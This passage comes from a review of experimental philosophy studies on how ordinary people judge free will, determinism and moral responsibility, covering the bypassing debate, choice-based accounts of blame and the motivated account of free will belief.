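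$$Y = cX, \qquad M = aX, \qquad Y = c'X + bM.$$

Here $c$ is the total difference that the story makes to responsibility, $a$ is the difference it makes to bypassing, and $b$ is how strongly bypassing predicts responsibility among people who read the same story. The total then has two parts:

$$c = c' + ab.$$

The product $ab$ is the part of the story's effect on judgments of responsibility that runs through bypassing, and $c'$ is the rest. Murray and Nahmias found that once they took bypassing into account, the choice of story made no further difference to these judgments. They concluded that bypassing largely explained the difference between the stories, and so that most people who seem to be incompatibilists have misunderstood determinism.

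Rose and Nichols, in *The Lesson of Bypassing*, object that the method assumes the direction of causation it seems to prove. The researchers assigned the stories, so a participant's scores can't have affected which story she read. But they only observed $M$ and $Y$, and either could have caused the other. Someone who knows that the road is wet can predict that it has been raining, although wet roads do not cause rain. When Murray and Nahmias swapped the two scores and ran the analysis again, they found mediation in that direction too. Finding no mediation would have counted against the bypassing account, but the mediation they found is also compatible with at least one other explanation.

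A second experiment gives Murray and Nahmias better evidence, because they tried to change bypassing directly. They added a passage saying that in Universe A people's beliefs, desires and decisions are part of the causal chains that lead to their actions. Bypassing answers became less common and attributions of responsibility went up, as their account predicts. But Rose and Nichols point out that the share of bypassing answers about Universe A fell only from 66% to 49%. About half of the participants still said that people's decisions had no effect, just after reading that they did, so either these participants were very careless or they meant something else by their answers.

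### Whether a determined decision is a decision

Rose and Nichols think that these people judge that nobody in a deterministic world makes decisions at all. If there are no decisions, then in a sense decisions have no effect. They compare this with saying that random processes have no effect on behaviour in a deterministic world, which is true because there are none. On their view, people first judge that determinism rules out free will and only then agree with the bypassing statements. These answers would then show that people think determinism rules out decisions as well as free will, and would not explain incompatibilism away.

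Their first experiment asked 60 people about either Universe A or Universe B, where decisions are undetermined. If bypassing comes first in the causal order, the universe people were asked about should not help to predict responsibility scores among those with the same bypassing score. If judgments about freedom and responsibility come first, the universe should not help to predict bypassing scores among people with the same responsibility score. The data fitted the second prediction well and the first one badly.

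The next experiment tested directly whether people think decisions exist in a deterministic universe. Among 95 people who had passed the comprehension questions, 47% of those asked about decisions said that people there do not make any. Only 12% of those asked about arithmetic said that people there do not add numbers, and nobody said that trees do not fall over. Agreement with bypassing, the claim that thoughts and wants have no effect on action, averaged 4.75 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.50 for numbers having no effect on the answers to sums and 2.00 for earthquakes having no effect on trees. If people misunderstood what "completely caused" means, they should have made the same mistake about earthquakes. This is a serious difficulty for the bypassing account. Still, 53% of those asked about decisions said that people in the deterministic universe do make them, so at most about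 half think that determinism rules out decisions.

Björnsson, in *Incompatibilism and “Bypassed” Agency*, doubts both explanations. He repeated the comparison between the abstract question and Bill's story with 155 people, and also asked them whether earlier events cause an action *by* affecting what the agent believes and wants. Anyone who thinks that beliefs and wants have no effect should reject this, but 122 people agreed, and they were slightly more likely than the others to accept the bypassing statements. Bypassing also left about half of the difference between the abstract and concrete answers unexplained. Björnsson suggests that many people take "no effect" to mean "no independent effect". In his view, they understand that Jill's desire moves her hand, but think it adds nothing of its own because something else produced it.

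In a further experiment, Björnsson asked participants whether people in each universe have beliefs and make decisions based on them. If Rose and Nichols were right, participants would accept the bypassing statements because they deny that such decisions occur, but this did not fit his data at all. His own explanation is that an abstract story directs attention to a chain of causes stretching back to the beginning of the universe, in which a person's motives are one link among many, whereas a story about Bill directs attention to Bill's motives. Björnsson thinks incompatibilism is probably a mistake, "but not that simple a mistake".

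Cova defends the bypassing account against both sets of results. In his study of the murdered aunt, participants tended to say that what the neighbour wanted had no effect, even when an implanted urge made him kill. Cova infers that they took "what he wants" to mean "what he *really* wants". They also leaned slightly towards accepting a statement like Björnsson's when John was directly controlling the neighbour's body, so the statement doesn't measure what Björnsson intended.

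In reply to Rose and Nichols, Cova simulated 200 participants whose answers about free will resulted from bypassing. He then added random errors, mostly to the bypassing scores, as would happen if people read the bypassing statements in different ways. When he ran the program that Rose and Nichols had used to find the best causal model, it gave the wrong causal order. The simulation shows that imprecise questions could have produced their statistical result, but not that they did.

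Cova's first reply makes the bypassing account less attractive. The account was attractive because it attributed a plain mistake to people, that of inferring from determinism that wants have no effect. If they mean instead that a person's *real* wants have no effect, they may be thinking that a want produced by the distant past is not truly one's own, as many incompatibilists do. Björnsson and Pereboom (2014), in *Free Will Skepticism and Bypassing*, distinguish sceptics who deny that the will has effects from sceptics who accept that it does but say that this falls short of the control that free will requires. Participants who accept the bypassing statements could belong to either group.

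### Two murderers in twenty countries

Determinism could threaten freedom in two ways. It leaves people with no *alternative possibilities*, since given the past and the laws of nature they could not have acted otherwise. It also means that they are not the ultimate *source* of their acts, because the causes go back to before they were born. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that a person can be responsible without alternatives. Hannikainen and colleagues tested both conditions, having alternatives and being the ultimate source, in a survey of 5,268 people in 20 countries and 16 languages.

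About half of the participants read a version of the story of Bill, who lacks both alternatives and sourcehood. The others read about Martin, who is deciding whether to kill a friend who is having an affair with his wife. Scientists have secretly put a chip in Martin's brain and will use it to change his mind if he decides against the murder. Martin decides to kill the friend and does so without the scientists interfering. He could not have avoided the killing, but the decision came from him. The table leaves out people who misunderstood the story they read, including nearly a third of those who read about Bill. The last three rows are averages on a scale from 1 to 7.

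| | Martin (no alternatives) | Bill (no alternatives, not the source) |
|---|---|---|
| Said that he acted freely | 82% | 47% |
| Control | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Blame | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| Deserved punishment | 6.0 | 5.0 |

The answers about Martin support Frankfurt and remove one reason for thinking that the ordinary concept is incompatibilist. The answers about Bill give natural compatibilists less support. Most participants did not think he acted freely, and on average they thought he had little control over the killing, but they still blamed him and wanted him punished. The stories also differ in length and in the killer's motive, as Hannikainen and colleagues acknowledge. But Bill's crime is worse, so its seriousness probably doesn't explain why he received less blame.

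The difference between the two men was clear in the Americas, Europe and the Middle East but much smaller in Asia. Participants in mainland China, Hong Kong, India and Indonesia gave Bill and Martin about the same blame and punishment. Hannikainen and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that people in East Asia tend to explain behaviour by the situation, and Westerners by the person's character. Someone who sees every act as a response to circumstances may not care much whether the agent was its ultimate source. This could explain the small gap, but not why Asian participants blamed Bill more than Europeans and Middle Easterners did. How much it matters to be the source of one's acts seems to vary between cultures, so a single account of the ordinary concept may not fit everyone.

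### What Cova's defence concedes

Cova thinks that natural compatibilism is the best approximation to the truth, but that there are too many controversies to call it definitive. One of his reasons for favouring it is that holding people responsible helps to regulate social life, and he can't see what anyone would gain by also requiring that wrongdoers' decisions be undetermined. That is a fair challenge, but a practice can involve beliefs that it doesn't need. For example, people who keep their oaths because they think the gods punish perjury also help to regulate social life.

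He also has new evidence against the claim that people see human choices as undetermined. He and Thibaud Giraud asked 4,430 volunteers to imagine being trapped in a time loop that kept returning them to the same moment. Most (72.5%) said that the people around them would always act in the same way unless they intervened, whereas nearly all of Nichols and Knobe's participants had said that our universe was like Universe B. The 72.5% then considered Bob, who kills his neighbour every time the loop repeats but whom they could easily talk out of it. Of these volunteers, 79% said that Bob acted freely and 91% that he was morally responsible. For Charlie, whom nobody could talk out of killing, the figures were 81% and 92%. Some volunteers may have pictured the loop as a replayed recording, without supposing that anything made the first run inevitable.

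Cova's largest concession is about free will itself. He re-examined data from other researchers and kept only people who had accepted that the agent in a concrete deterministic story had no chance of acting differently. They split almost evenly on whether he acted of his own free will, with 48% saying he did and 39% saying he did not, while 62% said he was fully morally responsible and 24% said he was not. Cova relies on the answers about responsibility because he defines free will as whatever control a person needs to be responsible. One of his reasons for this definition is that people care about free will mainly because of its connection with responsibility. But the definition makes step (1) of the four-step argument true automatically, at least on its moral reading, so it can't be used to show whether people need to judge an act free before they blame someone for it. Many of those who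 blamed Bill apparently did not need to.

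## The view that people blame on the basis of choice and intention, not free will

If many people blame Bill without judging that he acted freely, something else must guide their blame. In *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For*, Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) argue that people consider whether the wrongdoer meant to do what she did and whether she had *choice capacity*, the ability to choose between courses of action without serious constraint. The clerk who steals from the till had both the intention and the capacity. The clerk at gunpoint also meant to take the money, but the robber left her little choice. On their view, when people say that the first clerk acted "of her own free will", they mean that she intended to take the money and had a choice. Once people have judged her intention and choice, a separate judgment about free will does not affect their blame.

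### What people say free will means

The idea that "free will" is shorthand for choice comes from an earlier study, *From Uncaused Will to Conscious Choice*, in which Monroe and Malle (2009) asked 201 undergraduates at the University of Oregon to explain "in a few lines" what they thought having free will means. After reading some of the answers, they drew up three main categories, and then each coded all the answers independently. They coded an answer as choice if it mentioned deciding or choosing, as desire if it mentioned doing what one wants, and as freedom from constraint if it mentioned resisting limits such as physical ones or social demands. An answer could fall into more than one category. They agreed at least about 94% of the time in each category.

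Of the 180 students who gave usable answers, 65% mentioned choice, 33% desire and 29% freedom from constraint. Only one described anything like an uncaused cause, a decision "completely untouched by outside factors", and Monroe and Malle think that even this student probably meant freedom from outside pressure. They conclude that people ordinarily understand free will as a choice that fulfils one's desires and is free from constraints.

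Most students mentioned only one of these elements, so the full definition is a composite that few of them gave. The answers also don't show what people think a choice requires. For example, Monroe and Malle coded having "a choice or option to take one or more paths" as choice, but any libertarian would accept that definition. As they acknowledge, people may have views about causation that they don't mention when asked to define free will.

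They therefore also told the students that, according to neuroscientists, free will is an illusion and neural impulses cause all our behaviour. Of the 175 who responded, 49% rejected this, 26% accepted it and the rest wavered. Ninety-four gave a counterargument, and 52 of these appealed to choice, mostly without saying how choice works. Monroe and Malle infer that the ordinary concept includes no theory of how the brain produces choices. They tentatively count two thirds of the students as compatibilists, including everyone who fully accepted the neuroscientists' claim. But a student who agrees that free will is an illusion because neural impulses cause our behaviour sounds more like an incompatibilist.

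Members of the public interviewed by Monroe and Malle defined free will in terms of choice, as students in Oregon did, according to In-Mind's *Free will without metaphysics*. *Ordinary People Think Free Will Is a Lack of Constraint* (Vonasch, Baumeister and Mele, 2019) reports five experiments with 1,596 participants. Participants attributed less free will when they read about threats to it, such as unconscious influences or the lack of a soul. Lower ratings of the ability to make conscious decisions statistically accounted for the entire drop.

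If free will is simply unconstrained choice, then free will affects blame in any experiment where choice does. A separate measure of free will would predict nothing more, just as a census column for "bachelor" would predict nothing more about someone already recorded as an unmarried man. That wouldn't show that free will makes no difference to blame. But if free will is unconstrained choice plus something else, such as the absence of determining causes, and people blame on the basis of choice alone, then the extra part has no effect on blame. Monroe and colleagues seem to want both conclusions. They call free will a shorthand for choice and lack of constraint, but they also write that whatever concept people have seems "largely unrelated to human morality". These claims conflict, because choice and lack of constraint affect blame, and a shorthand for them can't be largely unrelated to morality.

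### Arguing people out of free will

The first of their four studies recruited 1,080 people online. About half rewrote 15 statements against free will in their own words, including "All behavior is determined by brain activity". The others rewrote neutral facts, such as how much of the Earth's surface the oceans cover. Agreement with the sentence "I have free will" averaged 66.8 out of 100 in the first group and 82.6 in the second, a substantial difference of 0.64 standard deviations.

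Each participant then did one of three tasks. Some could steal up to a dollar from another online worker. Others rated how much they blamed a worker who had stolen 80 cents, and the rest could punish that worker by taking away part of his pay. The statements against free will did not reliably change stealing ($d = 0.08$), blame ($d = 0.06$) or punishment ($d = 0.13$). The 95% confidence intervals run from slightly below zero to about 0.3, so the study rules out large effects but not small ones.

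Participants' belief in free will was also still fairly strong. The average reader of the hostile statements agreed more than she disagreed that she had free will, and her score on a longer questionnaire about free will was only 0.21 standard deviations lower. We can't tell from this what would happen to blame if people really gave up the belief. (Other researchers who have tried to weaken it report mixed results.)

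The study doesn't favour either account of free will, because it changed participants' general belief in free will and did not measure whether they thought the thief acted freely. Someone who has begun to wonder whether human beings have free will may still be sure that the thief took the 80 cents freely.

The second study did measure attributions. Monroe and colleagues divided 275 people on a public beach in Rhode Island into eight groups. Six groups each read a short text presenting a different threat to free will, based on genes and environment, brain scanning, a passage by the biologist Francis Crick, determinism, a supercomputer or destiny. A seventh read a text in favour of free will, and the eighth read nothing. Everyone then judged someone who had behaved badly. Differences between the groups accounted for about 3% of the variation in both blame and judgments of wrongness, which is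 roughly what chance alone would produce with eight groups of this size.

But the texts did not change attributions of free will either. Across the groups, 78% found it "certainly correct" that the wrongdoer had free will, and 92% that he had the capacity for choice. If blame depends on these attributions, we should expect it to be high when they are this common. Monroe and colleagues suggest that the texts failed to reduce blame because they did not change people's judgment of the wrongdoer's free will. That explanation gives free will a role in blame, so it fits the idea that free will is unconstrained choice much better than the idea that free will plays no such role.

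The gap between 92% and 78% is a small piece of evidence on the other side. At least 14% of the participants were certain that the wrongdoer could choose but weren't certain that he had free will, so the two expressions can't have meant quite the same thing to them. They may have thought free will requires something more metaphysical, or just wondered whether he was under pressure.

### A choice against a roll of a die

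In the third study, 191 university students rewrote the same two sets of statements. They then went to another room for what they believed was a separate experiment and watched a video of a game in which a player gets ten dollars of her partner's money. In one version she chooses how much to steal, and in the other a die roll determines the amount. Whether she chose the amount accounted for 27% of the variation in blame and 16% of the variation in how much money students would take from her as punishment. Whether the students had rewritten the hostile statements accounted for about 1% of each, and neither effect was statistically significant.

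The comparison is uneven because the die took the decision away from the player completely, whereas the hostile statements only lowered the students' agreement with "I have free will" from 82.9 to 66.7. The die also removed her intention to take the money, so the study can't separate the effect of choice from that of intention. A player who gets the money because of a die did not, in any ordinary sense, take it of her own free will, so someone who thinks that blame depends on attributions of free will would have predicted the same result. The study supports the claim that judgments about the particular agent matter more than general belief, but it doesn't show that those judgments are about something other than free will.

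Monroe and colleagues designed the fourth study to separate the effects of free will and choice. They wrote stories about an assault in which something impaired the attacker's free will weakly, moderately, strongly or not at all. In a pretest with 55 people, ratings of whether the attacker had free will fell as intended, from 6.60 with no impairment to 4.51 with strong impairment, on a scale from 1 to 7. Another 282 people each read one story and rated how much blame the attacker deserved and whether he had the capacity for choice. The four levels of impairment accounted for 34% of the variation in blame and 38% of the variation in choice ratings.

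They then ran the kind of mediation analysis that Murray and Nahmias had used for bypassing. The total effect of the level of free will on blame was 0.80, and it fell to 0.35 once choice ratings were in the model. So a little over half of the effect ran through choice:

$$0.80 = 0.35 + 0.45.$$

Monroe and colleagues add that choice ratings explained over five times as much of the variation in blame as free will did. But "free will" in this analysis was only a label for the story, the same for everyone who read it, while each participant gave their own choice rating. If two people read the same story and disagreed about how much the attacker could help what he did, their choice ratings would differ, and their blame probably would too, but the label would be the same for both. A fair comparison would need the same people to rate both free will and choice. When Shepherd collected similar ratings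 about Jim's punch, they rose and fell together.

The objection that Rose and Nichols raised against Murray and Nahmias also applies here. Participants may have blamed the attacker first and then rated his capacity for choice to match. If the direction of causation in the analysis is right, the result supports the view that free will largely consists in choice, since stories written to reduce free will also reduced choice, and blame fell with both. The remaining 0.35 might reflect an additional element of free will or the imprecision of measuring choice with a single question.

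### People who say "responsible" but not "free"

Evidence that blame does not depend on judgments of free will would have to come from people who blame someone they think was not free. Figdor and Phelan (2015), in *Is Free Will Necessary For Moral Responsibility?*, looked for such people. Their first study varied whether neuroscientists or psychologists would be able to explain all our decisions, whether this would make our behaviour predictable, and whether the people described lived on Earth or on Nahmias's planet Erta. Among the 147 participants who had read carefully, the case that stood out was the one in which neuroscientists explained the decisions of people on Earth. Average agreement that we have free will was then 3.56 on a scale from 1 to 7, just below the midpoint, while average agreement that we are morally responsible was 4.25, just above it.

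Figdor and Phelan followed this up with four studies that asked for yes-or-no answers. Each used a scenario in which neuroscientists can explain our decisions completely but can't predict them any better than they can today.

| Design | Participants | Yes to free will | Yes to responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups; "should we be held morally responsible" | 128 | 60% | 84% |
| Same people answer both; "should we be held" | 108 | 65% | 76% |
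| Same people answer both; "are we morally responsible" | 104 | 61% | 65% |
| Same, but the example is cheating at poker | 101 | 63% | 73% |

The gap of 24 percentage points in the first row shrank by more than half when the same people answered both questions. The word "should" may also have caused part of the gap. Figdor and Phelan point out that someone might think we should treat people as responsible even if they aren't. When they asked whether we *are* responsible, the gap was four points and no longer statistically significant. The gap returned when they replaced their original example, deciding to eat a banana, with cheating at poker, which a person could be blamed for.

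Figdor and Phelan conclude that ordinary people do not think free will is necessary for moral responsibility. That conclusion is too strong for a gap of about ten people in a hundred, in studies where most participants affirmed free will and most affirmed responsibility. Still, anyone who sincerely calls a person responsible but not free is not treating free will as a requirement, so even a minority of such answers is a problem for the traditional view.

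These answers are the best evidence for the idle reading. Some participants may have thought that brain chemistry is compatible with making choices but not with a further kind of freedom, and that blame doesn't require that freedom. We can't be sure, because Figdor and Phelan did not ask what participants meant by free will or whether they thought we would still make choices. The answers about Bill in the survey by Hannikainen and colleagues also support the idle reading.

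The order of the questions mattered too. In the second of the yes-or-no studies, 52 people answered the question about free will first, and 29 of them said yes to free will while 40 said yes to responsibility. Of the 56 who answered the question about responsibility first, 42 said yes to responsibility and 41 said yes to free will. The pattern in the poker study was similar but weaker. So people who have called someone responsible tend to then call him free, but people who have denied that he is free don't always then deny that he is responsible. If people treated free will as a requirement for responsibility, both inferences should come naturally to them.

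Figdor and Phelan suggest that judgments of free will may depend on judgments of responsibility, rather than the reverse. "He did it of his own free will" implies "he did it", so people have to identify someone as the one who did it before they can call him free. On this account, a broken rule or a surprising event makes people look for its cause. Judgments of responsibility come from finding that cause, and judgments of free will come from the separate task of explaining why the cause acted as it did.

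Being responsible in this sense is much weaker than deserving blame. Figdor and Phelan accept that a tree that blows over in a storm and kills a child is "responsible" for the death in their sense, but nobody thinks the tree deserves blame. Philosophers agree that a person has to do something in order to do it freely, but it could still be true that he deserves blame for it only if he did it freely. The effect of question order therefore needs another explanation. Figdor and Phelan mention that people who hold someone responsible may want to punish him, and may find that easier if they also call him free.

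Vierkant, Deutschländer and colleagues (2019), in *Responsibility Without Freedom?*, found a case in which judgments of freedom and responsibility move in opposite directions. Their 133 participants read eight short stories about Matthias, who picks a pen or signs one of two job contracts, either spontaneously or after careful thought. On a scale from 0 to 100, one group rated how free each action was, and another rated how responsible Matthias was for it. Deliberation lowered the average freedom rating from about 72 to 64 and raised the average responsibility rating from about 72 to 88.

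If freedom were simply unconstrained choice, it is hard to see why thinking carefully about a choice would reduce it. The result counts against treating the two as identical, at least in the sense of "free" these participants had in mind. That sense may not be the one that matters for blame. Matthias does nothing wrong, and people could have called his spontaneous acts free simply because he didn't agonize over them. His deliberate actions still scored well above the midpoint for freedom, so the result doesn't show that anyone thought him responsible but unfree.

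Vierkant and colleagues say that lay people's answers match semi-compatibilism, the view that determinism is compatible with responsibility whether or not it is compatible with freedom. They add that they did not test whether people explicitly endorse this view. Because none of the stories mentions determinism, the answers fit many other views equally well.

### When the killer wanted to do it

The evidence so far that choice matters for blame looks solid, whatever its relation to free will. *Identification, situational constraint, and social cognition* (Woolfolk, Doris and Darley, 2005) shows that other things matter too. In its stories, a different Bill discovers on holiday that his wife is having an affair with his friend Frank. On the flight home, hijackers order Bill to shoot Frank. In one version, Bill has already decided to kill Frank and pulls the trigger without reluctance. In another,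 he has decided to forgive Frank and is horrified. Woolfolk and colleagues use Harry Frankfurt's term and say that the first Bill *identifies* with the killing, meaning that he wholeheartedly embraces it.

They also varied how much choice Bill has. Under moderate constraint, troops have surrounded the plane and he could try to stall. Under high constraint, he has four machine guns pointed at him and the hijackers will kill him, Frank and ten others if he refuses. In the most extreme version, the hijackers inject him with a "compliance drug" and he watches his own hand fire the gun. The first experiment had 72 participants and the second, which added the drug, had 48. A third group of 48 students rated how free Bill was to act otherwise, in versions that left out his feelings about the killing. All averages below are on scales from 1 to 7.

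| | No constraint | Moderate | High | Drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to do otherwise | 6.63 | 5.21 | 3.08 | 1.98 |
| Responsible, if Bill identifies with the killing | – | 5.49 | 4.81 | 3.25 |
| Responsible, if he does not | – | 4.38 | 3.11 | 2.25 |

Constraint lowered responsibility, as the choice account predicts. But when the constraint was the same, participants held Bill more responsible if he wanted Frank dead. They can't have meant only that he caused the death, because a separate measure based on blame, guilt and wrongness showed the same pattern. Intention might explain the difference under high constraint, where he could be shooting either to kill Frank or to save the other passengers, but it can't easily explain the difference under the drug, where his hand moves by itself. Woolfolk and colleagues suggest that participants may have held him responsible for the desire, which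 was still his own. However, the ratings under the drug were below the midpoint and came from only about eight people per version.

Nobody asked these participants whether the willing Bill acted of his own free will, so their answers don't show that they held him responsible without thinking him free. They might have said yes, as most people in the 20-country survey did about Martin, who had no alternative either. In that case free will would matter to blame, but it would differ from unconstrained choice because it would consist partly in doing what one really wants, which a third of Monroe and Malle's students mentioned.

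### Whether a determined choice still counts

Monroe and colleagues conclude from their results that blame will survive even if science overturns a metaphysical belief in free will, because blame depends on choice. Morse says something similar about criminal law. This conclusion is justified if free will is something more than choice and people blame others without attributing it to them. Step (1) of the four-step argument is then false, and it doesn't matter what the extra part requires or whether anyone has it. But the evidence for this reading comes mainly from a minority of Figdor and Phelan's participants and from people who blamed Nichols and Knobe's Bill without calling him free.

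People's definitions of free will, and the studies in which judgments of free will, choice and blame fall together, fit better with the view that free will is mostly unconstrained choice. If that view is right, step (1) is roughly true, and whether determinism threatens blame depends on what people think a choice is. Nearly half of the people Rose and Nichols asked denied that anyone in a deterministic universe makes decisions. If they meant it, then on their view determinism threatens choice as much as it threatens free will. Someone who blames the clerk because she *chose* to take the money, but who thinks a determined choice is not a real one, faces the four-step argument even without using the words "free will".

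## The view that people attribute free will in order to blame

In Figdor and Phelan's studies, people who had called someone responsible tended to go on to call him free. One explanation is the *motivated account* of free will. According to Clark, Luguri and colleagues (2014), in *Free to punish*, people want to punish wrongdoers, and because they think only free acts deserve punishment, they judge that the wrongdoer acted freely. A shopkeeper who finds money missing from the till would first want to punish the clerk and then conclude that she took it of her own free will. Clark and colleagues think the wish to punish also strengthens general belief in free will, so the theft would leave the shopkeeper a little surer that human beings are free.

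If the account is correct, people blame someone before they judge whether he had free will, which reverses the order in step (1) of the four-step argument on its psychological reading. But the account assumes that people accept step (1) on its moral reading. If they thought that blame could be fair without free will, they would have no reason to exaggerate the clerk's freedom. So the motivated account also conflicts with Monroe and colleagues' claim that people's concept of free will is largely unrelated to morality.

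### What a biased judgment is evidence of

Suppose football fans call a handball deliberate much more readily when a rival player commits it. Their verdicts would be a poor guide to what "deliberate" means, because they would depend on the player's team even when the player's movements were the same. But the verdicts would be good evidence that the fans use the word to get the referee to penalise the other team.

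Likewise, if people call a robber free because they want to punish him, those who said that Jeremy Hall robbed the bank of his own free will may not have a concept that is compatible with determinism. They may just have wanted to punish a bank robber. Their answers would still show that people use the concept to justify punishment. (This can't explain the similar answers about his jogging.)

Even biased judgments have limits, which are evidence about the ordinary concept of free will. In Cova's study, a neighbour killed a woman while someone else controlled his body, and participants rated his responsibility near the bottom of the scale. People apparently can't persuade themselves that just anyone is responsible for a killing, however much they want to punish it.

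Clark's dissertation, *A motivated account of free will belief*, has some direct evidence about the function of the belief. Punishing people can be distressing, and she found in a survey and an experiment that a stronger belief in free will eased the distress. Peter Ditto, a co-author of the 2014 paper, gave Yale Daily News an example from the courts. When people decide whether to try an adolescent as an adult, they often think that a more serious crime deserves a harsher punishment because it came from free will, even though committing a worse crime doesn't make an adolescent more mature.

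Clark and several co-authors see their findings as support for Nietzsche, who held that people invented free will to satisfy an instinct to judge and punish. His claim goes well beyond the experiments. *Free will beliefs and motivation to punish*, a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, points out that most participants already believed in free will, so the experiments can at most show that the wish to punish strengthens the belief, not that it creates it.

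### The corrupt judge and the cheat sheet

The 2014 paper contains five studies. In one, some participants read an article about a corrupt judge and others read about a job search. They then rated statements such as "People have complete free will" from 1 to 5, and those who had read about the judge agreed more. In another, participants read about an unemployed man who either robs a house or takes an aluminium can from a recycling bin. Those who read about the robbery had a stronger desire to punish him, and the stronger this desire was, the more responsibility they attributed to him and the more they believed in free will.

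Clark and colleagues also tested the idea outside the laboratory. Students on a university course received an e-mail about either a cheat sheet found after their last test or an upcoming class activity. Those who learned of the cheating recommended harsher punishments for cheats and expressed more belief in free will. An advantage of this study is that the students thought the offence was real and had reason to resent it. But cheating is a vivid example of choice, since some students cheat and others in the same position don't. Thinking about it could strengthen belief in free will even in someone who doesn't want to punish anybody.

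A comparison of countries also found stronger belief in free will where crime and murder rates were higher. This adds little support for the view, because countries with a lot of crime differ from others in many ways, including wealth and religion.

### Whether breaking a norm is enough

Monroe, who had defended the view that people blame on the basis of choice, later tested the motivated account with Dominic Ysidron. *Not so motivated after all?* (Monroe and Ysidron, 2019) reports two exact replications of the earlier studies, one close replication and a new experiment. Reading about immoral behaviour did not increase general belief in free will in any of the replications. But participants attributed more free will to people who behaved immorally than to people who did something neutral.

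Monroe and Ysidron think that people attribute more free will to anyone who departs from a norm, whether the act is good, bad or merely strange, because they infer that the person must really have wanted to do it. They think that blame has nothing to do with it. For example, we learn little about a man's desires if he wears a suit to the office, but if he wears one to the beach we assume that he wanted to, although nobody wishes to punish him. The new experiment supported this prediction. If they are right, attributions of free will are better evidence about the concept than the motivated account implies, because the attributions depend on something about the agent. Monroe and Ysidron conclude that having free will means making choices based on one's desires and being able to overcome constraints.

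Judgments about good deeds seem at first to favour the norm-violation account, since nobody wants to punish good deeds. In *Are morally good actions ever free?* (Clark, Shniderman and colleagues, 2018), 175 students each read one of three news stories in which a thief stole expensive lasers from a children's cancer hospital, a hospital administrator bought them, or a donor gave them. The students rated whether the person chose freely, could have made other choices and exercised his own free will. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were 6.05 for the thief, 5.71 for the donor and 4.56 for the administrator. The difference between the thief and the donor was small enough to be due to chance.

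Clark and colleagues explain the donor's rating by a wish to praise him, so both accounts fit the result. In their mediation analysis, the wish to blame or praise partly explained the attributions, but they acknowledge that the analysis also worked with the two swapped, and they think causation probably runs both ways. Another possible explanation is that the students rated the administrator as less free because he had less choice. Buying equipment is part of his job, whereas nobody has to steal lasers or give them away. This explanation requires neither a motive nor a broken norm.

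Other results distinguish the two accounts better. Clark found in her dissertation that thinking about other people's immoral acts raised attributions of free will, but thinking about one's own did not. My lie breaks the same norm as yours, but I have less desire to punish myself for it. I also know more about the pressures I was under, which could explain the difference. She also found that general belief in free will rose only if the victims were morally good people. It is hard to see why robbing a good person would show that the robber had a stronger desire than robbing a bad one would, but people may well be keener to punish it.

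Researchers can also separate them by keeping the act the same and varying who judges it. Jim Everett, Clark and their colleagues did this with American liberals and conservatives in 14 studies, described in The Psychologist's *We tend to see acts we disapprove of as deliberate* (2020). Conservatives generally attribute more free will than liberals do. The difference disappeared for acts that both groups find equally immoral, such as spreading malicious rumours about a colleague. It reversed for acts that liberals condemn more, such as complaining to a school because a child's teacher is transgender. The agent's circumstances can't explain the reversal, since both groups read about the same people. But the reversal became statistically significant only after the researchers enlarged the sample, which makes a chance result more likely. Liberals may also find such a complaint more abnormal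 than conservatives do, in which case the norm-violation account could explain the reversal too.

Walsh (2024), in *The Impact of Perceived Morality, Normality, and Agency on Free Will Attributions*, tested both accounts and found problems for each. Her participants attributed more free will to praiseworthy acts as well as blameworthy ones, so the wish to punish can't be the only cause. But they often attributed more free will to expected acts than to unexpected ones, especially when pressure from the situation could explain the unexpected act. Walsh still thinks the norm-violation account did somewhat better, but her results suggest that it needs an amendment. On the amended account, people who see something unexpected look for an explanation, and they judge the agent more free if they find a strong desire but less free if they find pressure.

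### Fourteen more studies

Clark, Winegard and Shariff (2019), in *Motivated free will belief*, replied to Monroe and Ysidron with 14 new studies of 4,014 people. They report that the wish to punish consistently raised both attributions of free will and general belief in it. The effects remained in eight studies where participants rated the immoral act as no more of a departure from the norm than the act in the comparison story, which is the best evidence that norm violation is not the whole explanation.

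They also carried out three meta-analyses, which combine the results of existing studies. These give the size of an effect as a correlation $r$ between the story people read and the judgment they made. For two groups of equal size, it converts to a difference in standard deviations as follows:

$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}.$$

| | Number of studies or comparisons | Participants | $r$ | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
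| Attributions of free will | 22 | 7,619 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| General belief in free will | 27 | 8,100 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

So the effect is moderate on attributions and small on general belief. Some questions about general belief also mention moral responsibility, which a person who wants to punish would naturally affirm. Leaving out everything that might have this problem reduced the correlation only slightly, to 0.12.

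The way researchers measured general belief mattered more. Monroe and Ysidron used a long questionnaire that mixed the free will items with items from three other scales, and the average correlation for this method was only 0.04. Shorter measures that participants completed sooner gave correlations from 0.09 to 0.28. This may explain why the replications failed. It also suggests that the change in belief is slight or brief, if a few questions about other topics are enough to hide it.

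The comparison story mattered even more. The correlation with attributions of free will was 0.30 when researchers compared an immoral act with a neutral one, but 0.05 when they compared it with another bad act. Clark and colleagues report that the average effects were larger without the studies that used a bad act for comparison. If the wish to punish raises attributions of free will, people should think a murderer freer than a shoplifter, because they usually want to punish the murderer more. Those studies are therefore relevant, although one could defend leaving them out because both stories make people want to punish someone. The near absence of a difference between bad acts means either that even a mild wish to punish has almost the full effect, or that something else about the neutral stories produces most of the effect. The hospital administrator's job might be one such feature.

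In the published version, *Motivated Free Will Belief* (2021), Clark, Winegard and Shariff call the evidence "not dispositive" but think much of it supports their view. That seems fair for the claim that people see wrongdoers as freer than people who do ordinary things. The claim that people do this *because* they want to punish is less well supported.

### Motives in answers about determinism

Nichols and Knobe suggested that emotion makes people hold Bill responsible for murdering his family in Universe A. Clark, Winegard and Baumeister (2019), in *Forget the Folk*, think the cause is a desire to preserve moral responsibility, which need not involve strong emotion. On their account, people who want to hold wrongdoers responsible will say that determinism allows it. This would explain why Feltz and Cova found that emotion has little effect. Clark and colleagues say the studies behind that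 finding compared bad acts with worse ones, so readers of either story would have wanted to hold someone responsible.

They also cite the answers to another question that Nahmias and colleagues asked about Jeremy Hall, which was whether he could have chosen not to do what the computer predicted. When he robbed the bank, 67% said that he could have, compared with 45% when he went jogging and 35% when he saved a child. The higher figure for the robbery seems to reflect a desire to hold him responsible, but a desire to praise him should also have raised the figure for saving the child.

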